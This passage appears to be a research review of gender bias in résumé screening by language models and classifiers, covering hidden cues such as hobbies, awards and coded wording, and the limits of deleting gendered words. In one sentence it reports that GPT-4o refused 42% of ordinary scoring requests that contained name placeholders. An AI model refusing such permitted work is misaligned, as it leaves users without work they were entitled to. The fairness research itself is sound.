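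Rewording a prompt doesn't always remove a gap. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models* describes differences of a few percentage points that persisted after researchers altered the prompt, changed the description of the district, or left out interview transcripts. The article takes this as a sign that the differences came from how developers had trained the models.

### Hobbies and activities in Singapore

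Tan and colleagues tested how models respond to cues that remain after an employer removes names. They took 100 job descriptions from Singapore, covering 20 occupations, and had a language model write a résumé for each. Each résumé had a few weaknesses, such as slightly too little experience, so that its score could rise as well as fall. They then made 40 versions of each, with languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested one of two genders and one of four ethnic groups, for a total of 4,100 résumés including the originals.

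They first measured how well Gemini 3 Flash could infer gender as they added one kind of marker after another:

| Markers on the résumé | F1 for gender |
|---|---|
| None | 0.47 |
| Languages | 0.47 |
| Languages and activities | 0.77 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.86 |
| All four, including hobbies | 0.98 |

Activities brought the largest gain, but they were added before volunteering and hobbies, which repeat some of the same information, so hobbies might have seemed more important in another order. People could also infer gender from the markers. The F1 score of 32 professionals in Singapore rose from 0.42 without markers to 0.96 with all of them, although they still declined to guess the gender for 22.5% of the résumés.

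Next, 18 models judged the applicants. In one test, each model gave every résumé for a job a score from 1 to 100. A group succeeded if at least one of its five résumés got the highest score for that job. Since the qualifications were identical, every group should have succeeded for every job, but on average a group succeeded for only about 30% of them. Most of this shortfall affected all groups, because the models gave different scores to résumés that differed only in details such as hobbies. The gap in success rate between the best and worst of the eight groups averaged 6.3 percentage points.

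Within each of the four ethnic groups, résumés with male markers ranked higher than those with female markers, by 0.79 to 1.15 places in a ranking of the eight groups. Ranks don't show how large the underlying difference is, but the whole range averaged 6.3 points, so the gender gap within an ethnic group was probably smaller than that.

In the other test, a model compared each marked résumé with the original, which had no section for languages or hobbies. It never compared a woman directly with a man. Male markers did better than female ones for Chinese and Caucasian applicants, but worse for Indian and Malay applicants. Marked résumés tended to beat the originals, with every ethnic group winning between 56% and 65% of its comparisons, averaged over both genders and counting ties as half a win. A lower result for female markers therefore doesn't mean that an applicant would have done better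 by leaving her hobbies out.

Some of the markers may also indicate ability. The lists for Chinese men include a robotics club and the presidency of a Chinese chess club, while those for Chinese women include ceramics, netball and Girl Guides. An employer hiring a programmer might reasonably give some credit for robotics. Tan and colleagues reply that the groups ranked similarly in male-dominated, female-dominated and mixed jobs. But the win rates they give for this average men and women together within each ethnic group.

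The figures for Chinese men suggest that the effect of gender did depend on the type of job. Chinese men ranked first in 12 of the 18 models for male-dominated jobs and in 15 for mixed jobs, but in only four for female-dominated jobs. Chinese applicants as a whole still had the highest win rate in female-dominated jobs, so male markers had probably lost much of their advantage there.

Requiring the models to give two or three sentences of reasons before the verdict did not reliably reduce the gap between the best and worst groups. The average gap rose from 6.5 to 7.2 points in the comparisons and from 6.3 to 7.2 in the scoring. The gap shrank for nine models and grew for nine in the comparisons, and shrank for eight and grew for ten in the scoring. Such small changes could easily be due to chance.

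### Awards and memberships that name a group

A women's chess club is closer to another kind of cue, an entry that openly names a group but describes something the applicant has done. In an earlier study, *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024), Glazko and colleagues added disability-related awards to a résumé. *Before a Human Reads the Name* reports that GPT-4 ranked the résumé lower with the awards than without them. An award should help an applicant if it has any effect, so the lower ranking is hard to explain by merit.

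*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* used a similar method for gender and race. The researchers had language models write a résumé that met a job's requirements and then reword it, which gave them two equally qualified applicants. They added an award and a position in an organisation to the end of each résumé. A Black woman applying for a software job might be "Chair, Black Women in Computer Science Initiative", and a White woman might have an award from the American Society of Women in Industry. Nine models read 2,224 such pairs and could choose the first applicant, the second or neither, and "neither" was always the right answer.

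The models wrongly preferred White men at a rate of 0.14, White women at 0.22, Black men at 0.24 and Black women at 0.25. When only the applicants' names indicated race and gender, all four rates were between 0.10 and 0.12, so the awards and memberships had a much larger effect than names did. The gender gap was 0.08 among White applicants and 0.01 among Black applicants. Mentioning women in an award or membership seems to have added little when it already mentioned a racial minority.

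These results suggest that listing a women's organisation on a résumé can help an applicant when a language model assesses it. But the researchers compared the four groups only with one another, and didn't test a résumé with an award from an organisation that names no group. The White man's award came from a "European Men's Professional Association", an unusual entry on a résumé, so some of the gap could be a penalty for that entry rather than a bonus for the women's awards.

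The results also varied between models. This table shows how often five of them chose the man, the woman or neither from equally qualified pairs:

| Model | Nurse practitioner: man / woman / neither | Wind turbine technician: man / woman / neither |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1% / 2% / 97% | 7% / 4% / 89% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17% / 31% / 53% | 29% / 38% / 33% |
| GPT-4o mini | 28% / 33% / 39% | 33% / 49% / 18% |
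| GPT-5 | 9% / 9% / 82% | 17% / 17% / 66% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% / 1% / 99% | 0% / 1% / 99% |

(The paper also covers software engineers, but it prints the same numbers for gender and for race, so at least one of those sets must be a mistake.)

GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B both look fair to men and women here, but Llama does so partly because it often chooses neither applicant. The researchers also tested pairs in which one applicant was better qualified. When the two differed by a single qualification, GPT-5 chose the better applicant in 83% to 90% of pairs, depending on which model had written the résumés. Llama did so in only 44% to 50%, mostly because it chose neither.

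In an audit of eight AI platforms, several that seemed relatively unbiased could not distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience. Webster calls this the "Illusion of Neutrality". An auditor should therefore check that a tool can identify the better applicant before treating equal results as a sign of fairness.

*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* also made the models choose one applicant from each pair of equally qualified candidates. The models selected White men least often, though GPT-5's choices were again nearly even. Forced choices can magnify a tiny preference, as Chen and Xiao's experiment showed, but here the preference for women also appeared when the models could decline to choose. For a German-speaking sales job, the differences shrank or reversed. The researchers think the language requirement played a part, perhaps because listing a "European" society suggested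 that the applicant spoke German.

### Names, pronouns and wording in salary estimates

Salary estimates gave the opposite result. *Before a Human Reads the Name* used 2,484 public résumés without names and made twelve versions of each, a woman's and a man's for each of six racial or ethnic groups. All twelve listed the same jobs, qualifications and skills. Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral) estimated a salary for every version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior hiring expert with fairness training.

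When the models based their estimates on the whole profile, the male versions had the higher average in all ten combinations of model and role. The gap ranged from 0.98% to 2.82% of the female versions' average, or from $756 to $2,715 a year.

The two versions differed in wording as well as name. A woman's résumé might open with "empathetic" and call her a "people manager", while a man's opened with "decisive" and called him a "technical lead". To separate the effects of identity and wording, the researchers took 300 of the résumés and made four versions of each, combining a female or male identity header (name, title and pronouns) with female-coded or male-coded wording. GPT-3.5 had been retired by then, so this part covers four models. The table shows the percentage by which each change from female to male raised the estimate. Brackets mark effects that were not statistically significant.

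| Model | Ordinary recruiter: header | Ordinary recruiter: wording | Senior expert: header | Senior expert: wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | (−0.41) | +1.03 | (−0.19) | +1.49 |
| DeepSeek | +1.47 | +1.03 | (+0.45) | +1.51 |
| Llama | +1.33 | +2.34 | +1.99 | +1.68 |
| Mistral | +1.19 | +2.48 | (+0.47) | +2.85 |

Male-coded wording raised the estimate in all eight cases, while a male header clearly did so in only four. In those four, the header accounted for 32% to 59% of the total gap. Removing names, titles and pronouns would therefore have left much of the gap, and sometimes nearly all of it.

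The wording makes this experiment relevant to proxy words. Much like "executed" in Amazon's models, "decisive" brings extra credit, and men may use it more often. But a language model had written the phrases to fit common stereotypes, and the researchers didn't check them with human readers. Some phrases also describe different work. A "technical lead" may earn more than a "people manager", so part of the wording effect could reflect a reasonable guess about the job.

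The design also maximises the difference in wording between the groups, because every male version had male-coded wording and every female version had female-coded wording. Real applicants' wording is more mixed. If male-coded wording raised an estimate by 2%, and the share of men who used it was ten percentage points higher than the share of women, it would add only 0.2% to the gap between the group averages. But a woman who described herself as empathetic instead would still miss out on the full 2%.

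The wording also affected what the models wrote about applicants. The researchers asked for a short recommendation with each résumé and measured the share of adjectives that expressed warmth. With Mistral as the ordinary recruiter, male-coded wording lowered that share by 5.3 percentage points. Much of the drop came from the model repeating words from the résumé, but a difference of 2.1 points remained after the researchers removed the adjectives that appeared in only one set of wording. A recruiter who read these recommendations would see the stereotype repeated.

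### Why the studies point in different directions

Several other studies from 2026 found an advantage for women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models in a Japanese setting, and all five gave higher average scores to résumés with women's names. The difference was significant for four of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, but not for Llama 3.3 70B. In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) stated each applicant's gender and collected 17,280 ratings from 18 models. Women received slightly higher ratings for jobs, credit and rented housing. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), women were 14.46% more likely to be hired than otherwise identical men, averaged over all models.

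| Study | Gendered cue | What the model did | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Activities, volunteering, hobbies | Scored one résumé at a time | Men |
| *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* | Awards and memberships, or names | Chose one of two applicants, or neither | Mostly women |
| *Before a Human Reads the Name* | Name, title, pronouns and wording | Estimated a salary | Men |
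| Gao and colleagues | Names | Decided on an interview | Men in one 2023 model, women in ten of twelve later ones |
| *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* | Names | Scored résumés | Women |
| Chupilkin | Stated gender | Rated applicants from 0 to 100 | Women |

Much of the disagreement follows the type of cue. Women tended to do better when the text openly indicated gender, through a name, a direct statement or a women's society, while men tended to do better when it contained stereotyped content, such as robotics or the word "decisive". GPT-4o mini showed both patterns, choosing women more often than equally qualified men for both jobs in the earlier table but estimating higher salaries for the male versions of a résumé. Changing only the name, title and pronouns did not significantly affect its salary estimates, so the gap came from the other wording.

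Developers may have trained their models against bias mainly with the cues that testers usually check, such as names and pronouns. That would leave the associations of "decisive" and "empathetic" largely intact. A simpler possibility is that a model might credit technical leadership and robotics because they look useful to an employer, without any link to gender. Hobbies that hardly any employer needs would make a better test. Tan and colleagues' lists include fantasy football for men and yoga for women, but these hobbies always appear together with other markers.

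The task matters as well. A DeepSeek model acting as an ordinary recruiter estimated pay 1.47% higher when only the identity header changed from female to male. In Gao and colleagues' interview test, DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured women by 2.12 percentage points. The two studies may have used different versions of the model, but the questions also differed. A salary estimate is partly a prediction of what employers pay, and women earn less than men on average. A model can reproduce that gap in its estimates and still favour women when choosing whom to interview.

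The direction of the bias can also change with the kind of job, as it did in the Bocconi experiment, so a study of software engineers and a study of nurses could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

Some of the conflict comes from comparing different types of model. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested embedding models, which rank résumés by similarity to a job advertisement. According to the summary in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, these models favoured women's names in only 11.1% of tests. Embedding models don't write answers, so developers can't train them on people's preferences between answers the way they train chatbots.

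Even embedding models don't all favour the same group. Seshadri and colleagues looked at the top 10% of résumés that each model retrieved. White women were the most common group 48% of the time with a model from Cohere, but only 5% of the time with one from Mistral, where White men were the most common group 73% of the time. The résumés and names were the same, so the difference must come from the models. Seshadri and colleagues could not explain it without details of how the companies had trained the models.

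Finally, the form of the answer determines which differences an auditor can see. A salary in dollars can reveal a gap of 1%, but a yes/no answer hides any effect too small to change the decision. In Gao and colleagues' test, even GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the man and the woman the same answer in about 95% of pairs. Ratings can also bunch together near the top of the scale. In Chupilkin's hiring test, the lowest average among eight groups was 92.71 out of 100, for White men without degrees.

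The 14.46% in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* is a relative advantage, while the 2.12 points for DeepSeek-V3.1 is an absolute gap, so the two results may be closer than they look. If a model hired 20% of the men, a relative advantage of 14.46% would mean that it hired 22.9% of the women, a gap of 2.9 points.

### Women's colleges and the newest models

Amazon's models also penalised the names of two women's colleges, but there is much less evidence on how language models treat such names. The closest experiment covered universities in general. In *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2024) asked four versions of ChatGPT what opening offer a new graduate should make when negotiating with Google. They varied the graduate's pronouns, university and subject, and sent each version 98,800 prompts.

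Changing the university substantially changed the recommended salary, but many of the differences were not consistent between versions of ChatGPT. A language model can therefore respond to a university's name, though this doesn't show how it treats women's colleges. The models date from 2023 and 2024. The prompt also said that Google was already hiring the graduate, so a model could recommend a normal salary for a graduate of a women's college and still rank her résumé below others at an earlier stage.

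A brief search found no experiment comparing otherwise identical résumés that name either a women's college or a well-matched mixed college, and no test of "women's chess club" against "chess club" in a current language model. The awards in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* come closest, but they are professional honours, and a model may treat a leading role in a women's engineering society differently from a hobby.

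The search also found no résumé audit that clearly covers models released in the second half of 2026. The newest model in Gao and colleagues' study came out in April 2026. OpenAI's models favoured men in 2023 but treated men and women almost equally by GPT-5.4-mini, less than three years later, so an employer can't assume that a result for an older model holds for its successor.

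## What deleting gendered words does and does not fix

If a classifier penalises "women's", deleting the word from every résumé and retraining the classifier removes the penalty on that word. But part of that penalty can shift to other words that women use more often than men.

### A second word takes over

In the example with 10,000 applicants, the firm hired 10% of the men and 5% of the women, and "women's" appeared on 20% of the women's résumés and 0.5% of the men's. Suppose that "dance" appears on 30% of the women's résumés and 3% of the men's. Suppose also that the word did not influence the firm's decisions and that, within each gender, it is equally common on résumés with and without "women's".

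A classifier trained on both words gives "women's" a weight of −0.50 and "dance" a weight of −0.35. The average gap in log-odds between men and women is the sum of each weight's size times the difference in how often the two groups use the word: 0.50 × 0.195 + 0.35 × 0.27, or about 0.19.

The engineers delete "women's" and retrain. The firm hired 54 of the 840 applicants with "dance" on their résumés (30 of 600 women and 24 of 240 men) and 846 of the other 9,160. The odds ratio is 0.68, so the weight of "dance" becomes −0.39, and the gap is 0.39 × 0.27, or about 0.11. Deleting the more obviously gendered word removes less than half of the gap.

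| Words on the résumé | Women | Men | Predicted chance before deletion | Predicted chance after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 120 | 1 | 4.3% | 6.4% |
| "women's" only | 280 | 39 | 5.9% | 9.2% |
| "dance" only | 480 | 239 | 6.8% | 6.4% |
| Neither | 1,120 | 7,721 | 9.4% | 9.2% |

Deleting "women's" helps the 400 women who wrote it. The 480 women who wrote only "dance" do slightly worse than before, because the model now penalises "dance" more. An engineer who checked only the résumés that used to contain "women's" would see a clear improvement and miss the decline in the other group.

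Retraining moves the penalty to other words. If the engineers had instead set the weight of "women's" to zero and left the rest of the classifier alone, "dance" would have stayed at −0.35 and the gap would have been 0.09. Amazon may have made either kind of edit. The difference is small with two words, but with thousands of correlated words, retraining can shift the penalty onto many more of them.

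Deletion can also fail if the software puts a marker where the deleted word stood, as it often does. If only gendered words get the marker, "captain of the (blank) chess club" is as revealing as the original. In the example, a marker that replaced only "women's" would get the same weight of −0.50 after retraining. Using the same marker for "men's" would barely help, because few clubs call themselves men's clubs. Removing the word without leaving a marker is safer.

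### The Bias in Bios experiment

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, tested the deletion of gendered words on 397,340 English biographies in 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. They collected the biographies by searching Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that began with a name followed by "is a" and an occupation. They cut the first sentence of each biography, which stated the occupation, and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest. They used the pronouns in each biography to determine the person's gender.

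They used three kinds of classifier. The simplest was logistic regression on a bag of words, with one weight per word. The second was logistic regression on the average of the biography's word vectors. The most complex was a recurrent neural network, which processes the words in order and uses attention weights.

The researchers trained each kind of classifier twice, once on the full text and once on text without explicit gender indicators. For the second, they deleted the person's first name and eleven words: "he", "she", "her", "his", "him", "hers", "himself", "herself", "mr", "mrs" and "ms". Words such as "women" and "husband" stayed in.

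The study's main measure was the true positive rate gap. The true positive rate is the share of people in an occupation whom the classifier correctly places there, and the gap is the women's rate minus the men's. With all words available, the bag-of-words classifier correctly classified 71% of the male surgeons but 54.5% of the female ones, a gap of −16.5 percentage points.

Such a gap makes an existing imbalance worse. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. Their share of the surgeons whom the classifier recognised was

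(0.146 × 0.545) / (0.146 × 0.545 + 0.854 × 0.71) = 11.6%

A recruiter who used the classifier to search for surgeons would therefore see a list with a smaller share of women than the profession has. After five such filters in a row, with the same recognition rates, the women's share would fall to 4.4%. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated ten rounds in which the gap in recognition rates depended on the women's share, and the imbalance kept growing.

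These labels recorded what people did for a living, not the decisions of a biased recruiter. The gap arises in the same way as the penalty from mismatched pools. The logistic regression learns "surgeon" by comparing surgeons with people in 27 other occupations, many of which have far more women. "She" therefore becomes evidence against "surgeon", which lowers the classifier's "surgeon" score even for women who are surgeons.

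The pattern extended across occupations. Whichever gender was in the minority in an occupation tended to have the lower true positive rate. The table shows how closely this gap followed women's share of each occupation, and gives the results of two further tests.

| Classifier | Correlation, all words | Correlation after deletion | Predictions changed by swapping indicators | Gender predicted after deletion |
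|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.85 | 0.74 | 5.5% | 65.5% |
| Averaged word vectors | 0.86 | 0.71 | 12.2% | not reported |
| Recurrent network | 0.82 | 0.74 | 4.6% | 68.2% |

For the swap test, the researchers removed first names from the test biographies and swapped male and female indicators, changing nothing else. Some of the changed predictions follow familiar stereotypes. The bag-of-words classifier correctly classified some female rappers only when their biographies used male pronouns, and it had originally labelled 14.7% of these women as models. Of the male paralegals it correctly classified only with female pronouns, it had originally labelled 7.1% as attorneys.

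The swaps show that explicit gender indicators affected the predictions, and deletion can remove that effect. If women and men in the same occupation wrote alike apart from those indicators, deleting them would leave both groups' texts with the same distribution. Any classifier would then have equal true positive rates for women and men, and nobody could predict gender from the remaining text better than by guessing.

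De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted gendered words from biographies and tested whether classifiers could still predict gender. They used 42,000 biographies, 1,000 of women and 1,000 of men from each of 21 occupations, so occupation did not help predict gender and random guessing would have been right half the time. Classifiers trained on the cleaned text were right 65.5% to 68.2% of the time.

Deleting gendered words made the gaps smaller, and the occupation classifiers stayed about as accurate as before in this task. But some occupations still had very large gaps. The correlation between the gaps and women's share of the occupation was still between 0.71 and 0.74, which means the remaining errors still tended to disadvantage whichever gender was in the minority. The correlation doesn't measure the size of the gaps, so it doesn't show how much of the problem deletion removed.

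To find out what the network used in place of pronouns, the researchers looked for words with high attention weights in a network trained to predict gender. "Women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female" consistently had high weights. The occupation network gave "women" more attention in every occupation after the explicit indicators were removed. Some of that increase may be mechanical, since attention weights add up to 1 and the pronouns' share had to go to other words. Pruthi and colleagues also showed that attention can be a poor guide to what a model uses, so the remaining gaps are stronger evidence than the attention weights.

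They also found that a network trained without "she" gave the word far more attention in a new biography than a network trained with it. This is probably because the vector for "she" is close to the vector for "women", which the network had already learned from. A firm that deletes gendered words from its training résumés therefore needs to delete the same words from incoming applications too.

De-Arteaga and colleagues compare deleting gendered words to hanging a curtain in orchestra auditions. The curtain hides the musician, but the sound of shoes can still reveal a woman, so orchestras also put down a carpet. In a biography, the equivalent of the shoes may be differences in how women and men describe themselves or in what they specialise in within an occupation, and the experiment can't separate the two.

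Later language models' accuracy at identifying occupations also varies with gender. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) put different first names into the same 270 biographies for each occupation and found that the model identified the occupation correctly more often when the name's gender matched the occupation's stereotype. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 on a reduced version of the dataset, where it was correct for 76% of women and 69% of men. The gaps within individual occupations were much larger, with a root mean square of 28.5 percentage points. Some occupations in the reduced dataset may include few women or few men, so part of that figure could be due to chance.

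### Stepwise deletion from 709,000 résumés

Biographies are a stand-in for job applications, and identifying someone's occupation is a different task from choosing whom to interview. Parasurama and Sedoc used real applications to technology firms and knew which applicants had received a callback.

The researchers first matched each man with a similar woman. Each pair had the same level of degree in the same broad field, experience within two years of each other, and similar skills and job titles. This left 348,000 résumés, half of them women's, and prevented a model from identifying women merely because they worked in different jobs. The researchers then deleted more and more text and measured how well a model could still predict gender, using AUROC (also called AUC), where 0.5 is chance.

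| Deleted from the matched résumés | Gender model | AUROC | AUROC within the same job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Word-based | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Names, email addresses and links | Word-based | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Also a list of gendered words | Word-based | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Also hobbies | Word-based | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| The same | BigBird | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Also the 100 most predictive words | BigBird | 0.81 | 0.80 |
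| Also the top 1,000 | BigBird | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Also the top 5,000 | BigBird | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Also the top 10,000 | BigBird | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Also the top 20,000 | BigBird | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Also the top 40,000 | BigBird | 0.54 | 0.52 |

The word-based model is a logistic regression on word counts that gives less weight to words found on many résumés. BigBird, a transformer built for long documents, also uses context and style. On the same cleaned résumés, it reached an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.75 for the word-based model. An employer who tested its deletions with a simple word-based model would therefore underestimate how well a modern screening tool could infer gender.

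Removing names made the largest difference in the early steps. Parasurama said that removing names alone "does very little" in an interview published as Emory Goizueta Business School's *Should we permit AI to determine gender and race from resumes* (2024). The fall from 0.85 to 0.78 is larger than that suggests, but 0.78 still leaves a great deal of information about gender. Hobbies contributed almost nothing once names and gendered words had been removed. This doesn't contradict what Tan and colleagues found about hobbies and gender, since their résumés contained hobbies chosen to signal gender.

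The list of gendered words included "mother", "waitress" and "him" but left out "mom", "actress", "lady", "brother" and "his". All five missing words were among the 20 words most strongly associated with one gender or the other in the BigBird model. Anyone who writes such a list by hand will probably make similar omissions, but these are among the easiest to fix.

Other words on the list of strong predictors are harder to deal with. "Hopper" and "grace" were the two most female-predictive words, presumably because of the Grace Hopper Celebration, a conference for women in computing. "Wellesley" was sixth. "Eagle" and "scout", probably from the rank of Eagle Scout, predicted a man, as did "married". Parasurama thinks that men mention marriage and children more readily because employers reward fathers and penalise mothers.

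To test how these deletions affect screening, Parasurama and Sedoc trained another BigBird model to predict callbacks from a résumé and details of the job. They then tested it on the same résumés as more and more words were removed. Its performance held until roughly 10,000 words had been deleted, when the AUROC for gender had fallen to about 0.7, and then began to decline. With 40,000 words deleted, gender was almost undetectable and the screening model was useless.

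A classifier can still penalise women substantially when its input predicts gender with an AUROC of 0.7. In the worked example, "women's" and "dance" together predict gender with an AUROC of 0.71. A classifier trained on those two words gives women an average predicted chance 1.3 percentage points below men's, about a quarter of the firm's real gap of five points. Parasurama and Sedoc measured how well gender could be predicted, but did not report whether removing the words improved the screening model's treatment of women.

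Their figures for the later steps may also overstate how much gender information the deletions hid, because they did not retrain the gender model. From the first 100 deleted words onwards, they removed words from the test résumés and reused the BigBird model they had already trained, which had learned to rely on those words. If it had learned to use "women's" and ignore "sorority", deleting "women's" would leave it with nothing to predict gender from, whereas a retrained model would learn to use "sorority". A screening model that an employer trained on cleaned résumés could do the same.

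The screening model faced a similar handicap if it was also trained on fuller résumés than those in the test. A version trained on the cleaned text might keep its performance for longer. Performance here means agreement with past callbacks. If recruiters had favoured men, part of the drop would come from the model reproducing that preference less well, and that part should not be recovered.

Alexander and colleagues did retrain their model after each deletion, but they studied recommendation letters and deleted far fewer words. With only the applicants' names removed, the model identified gender almost perfectly. Neutralising the other openly gendered words lowered its average accuracy to 57%, so this step removed most of the information the model could use.

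They then masked the ten nouns, ten verbs and ten adjectives that SHAP ranked as most gendered for each gender, and retrained. The same kind of model still averaged 56%. A second model went from 55% to 57%, which is probably noise. A third, Llama 2, fell to exactly 50% and apparently predicted "man" for nearly every letter. It may have found no signal, or its training may have failed. Masking up to 60 words therefore made little difference in two of the three models after retraining.

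### A gender-neutral word that gives gender away

A word can reveal gender even when it is the recommended neutral choice. The German study *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* provides an example. It combined each of 30 anonymous profiles from a job-matching company with 40 names, half women's and half men's. Several language models each wrote a résumé for every combination, or 1,200 résumés per model. Since each profile's qualifications were the same for every name, any systematic difference between women's and men's résumés came from the language model.

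Removing names from German text still leaves gendered words, because most German job titles have a male and a female form. The researchers deleted the section with personal details, removed names elsewhere and converted female titles to the basic form, so that "Beraterin" (a female consultant) became "Berater". Where the two forms were separate words, as with "Kaufmann" and "Kauffrau" (salesman and saleswoman), they replaced both with a common form. They then trained a logistic regression with lasso to predict the gender of the original name, and tested it on profiles not used in training.

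| Language model that wrote the résumés | Accuracy | AUC | Average number of words used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.5% | 0.900 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 87.7% | 0.915 | 6.9 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 67.0% | 0.754 | 11.0 |

For all three models, the lasso chose "Fachkraft" as a sign of a woman's résumé in all 30 runs. The word means "specialist" and applies to anyone, so many German employers use it as an inclusive alternative to "Fachmann" (a male specialist) and "Fachfrau" (a female one). The language models used it more often when the name was a woman's. The cleaning step had merged "Fachmann" and "Fachfrau" but not "Fachkraft", so the merged form became a sign of a man in GPT-4o-mini's résumés. In Gemini's résumés, "Profi", an informal word for a professional, was more common for men.

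This leak involves far fewer words than the one in the American résumés, where gender stayed partly visible after thousands of deletions. Fewer than five words on average were enough for an AUC of 0.900, and an engineer who knew about them could merge them into one form. The researchers don't report whether other words would then have taken their place. A broader search for stereotyped language, using established lists of assertive and caring words, found no consistent difference between women's and men's résumés.

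An applicant who uses a language model can avoid this problem by leaving her name out of the prompt and adding it afterwards. The size of the effect is unknown for résumés that people write themselves. The study also tested only whether gender could be recovered from the résumés. No screening model scored them, so the study doesn't show that "Fachkraft" would keep anyone from getting an interview. Chen and Xiao's test of ethnic cues found that models could often infer an applicant's background and still give almost identical scores.

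### Names as the only cue

Deletion works best when one removable item carries all the information about gender. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* tested this with Japanese names. Women's names raised the language models' scores by an average of 0.139 points, and a filter that replaced names with placeholders reduced this effect by 0.135 points. That result was almost certain in advance because the women's and men's versions were identical without the names, but it does show that the filter caught every name. The comparison excludes GPT-4o because it refused 42% of the requests that contained placeholders.

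Filters are less reliable on documents with varied layouts. In *Prioritize, Don't Decide*, Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues (2026) audited a tool that suggests the order in which academic hiring committees should read CVs. Before scoring, the tool tries to remove names, addresses, contact details and dates of birth. On 300 artificial CVs, it removed every email address but only 87.9% of phone numbers and, at first, 92.3% of surnames. It failed to detect names with a middle initial, such as "Ada K. Lovelace". Fixing this raised surname removal to 96.6%.

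In that tool, a missed name probably does little harm. Swapping names that suggest different genders and ethnic groups moved a CV's score by about 0.6 points out of 100, roughly as much as changing the phone number. Hiding the names of universities and employers had about twice the effect. Real institutions could have a larger effect, since the ones tested were invented. The developers leave universities and employers in because they help to identify suitable candidates.

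An employer that uses a ready-made language model doesn't retrain it, so deleting "women's" can't make the model learn a larger penalty on "dance". But the model may still infer gender from the remaining words.

### What disappears with the words

Deleting only the word "women's" from Maria Keller's résumé leaves her as captain of a chess club and raises her predicted chance of an interview to 57%. An engineer might delete the whole entry, worried that the rest of it may also reveal Keller's gender. Keller then loses the 0.2 that the classifier adds for "captain", and her chance is only 52%.

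Her degree is a more serious case. Suppose the classifier also added 0.6 to her score for a computer science degree. Deleting the whole line about Larkmoor College would remove both the 0.5 penalty and this 0.6 credit, lowering her score by 0.1. Replacing the college's name with "a college" keeps the degree but hides how selective the college is and how good its teaching was. A Larkmoor graduate gains from this if the classifier had learned a biased penalty for the name, and loses if the name had raised her score.

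Deleting the strongest predictors of gender from the technology résumés can also remove evidence of an applicant's qualifications. A talk at the Grace Hopper conference is a professional achievement, but deleting "Grace Hopper" turns it into a talk at an unnamed event. Alexander and colleagues found that masking "leadership" often changed their model's prediction from man to woman, but leadership may be the main quality a recommender wanted to describe. The researchers warn that neutralising every cue would hide good qualities and important experiences, and that their masked letters contained incomplete sentences that a human reader might not understand.

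Cues in free text are especially hard to remove without losing other content. Software can delete a name or a language from its own field on a form. Chen and Xiao point out that details of community work and interests are spread across whole sentences, so an employer has to cut the entire passage. Doing this for every applicant treats them alike, though it probably hurts recent graduates more than people with long careers, because activities make up more of a recent graduate's résumé. Doing it only for applicants whose activities reveal their background would be worse, because the models favour résumés with an additional section and only those applicants would lose theirs.

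Some applicants already make similar deletions. University of Toronto Mississauga's *Even diversity friendly employers discriminate against racial minority job seekers* describes a study in which about a third of the Asian and Black job seekers "whitened" their résumés. Some altered their first names, while others removed experience and achievements connected with their racial group. Hiding race improved minority applicants' chances of an interview. The parallel with gender is imperfect, but Maria Keller faces the same choice of whether to leave out a real achievement to avoid a penalty for what it reveals.

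Hiding identity can also harm the candidates it is meant to protect. Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015), in *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés*, evaluated a French trial with firms that had volunteered. The public employment service randomly sent these firms résumés with or without names. Firms that received anonymous résumés were less likely to interview and hire minority candidates than firms that received named ones. One reason is that the volunteer firms may already have treated these candidates well. Another is that recruiters who knew a candidate belonged to a minority had given less weight to negative signals on the résumé, and could no longer do so.

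Recruiters might similarly excuse a career break if they know the applicant is a woman who may have been caring for children. The French trial doesn't predict what a classifier would do, because it studied human recruiters' decisions and concerned minorities rather than women. But a classifier with no information about gender also can't learn to interpret a career break differently for women and men.

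### Problems that remain when the words are gone

Deleting gendered words does not change the labels. If a firm hired too few women, its records still link rejection to whatever women's résumés have in common, and this affects words that no one would want to delete. Suppose that, in the worked example, "Java" appears on 60% of the men's résumés and 40% of the women's, and that the firm ignored it when hiring. A classifier with "Java" as its only word would still learn a weight of +0.08, because the men were hired more often. Deleting "Java" would remove that bonus, but also any credit that Java experience deserves.

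Mohammadi and colleagues avoid this source of bias by never training their tool on past hiring outcomes. Each committee labels a few CVs from the current pile, and when the session ends, the tool discards what it has learned. The tool can still learn the committee's own preferences from those labels.

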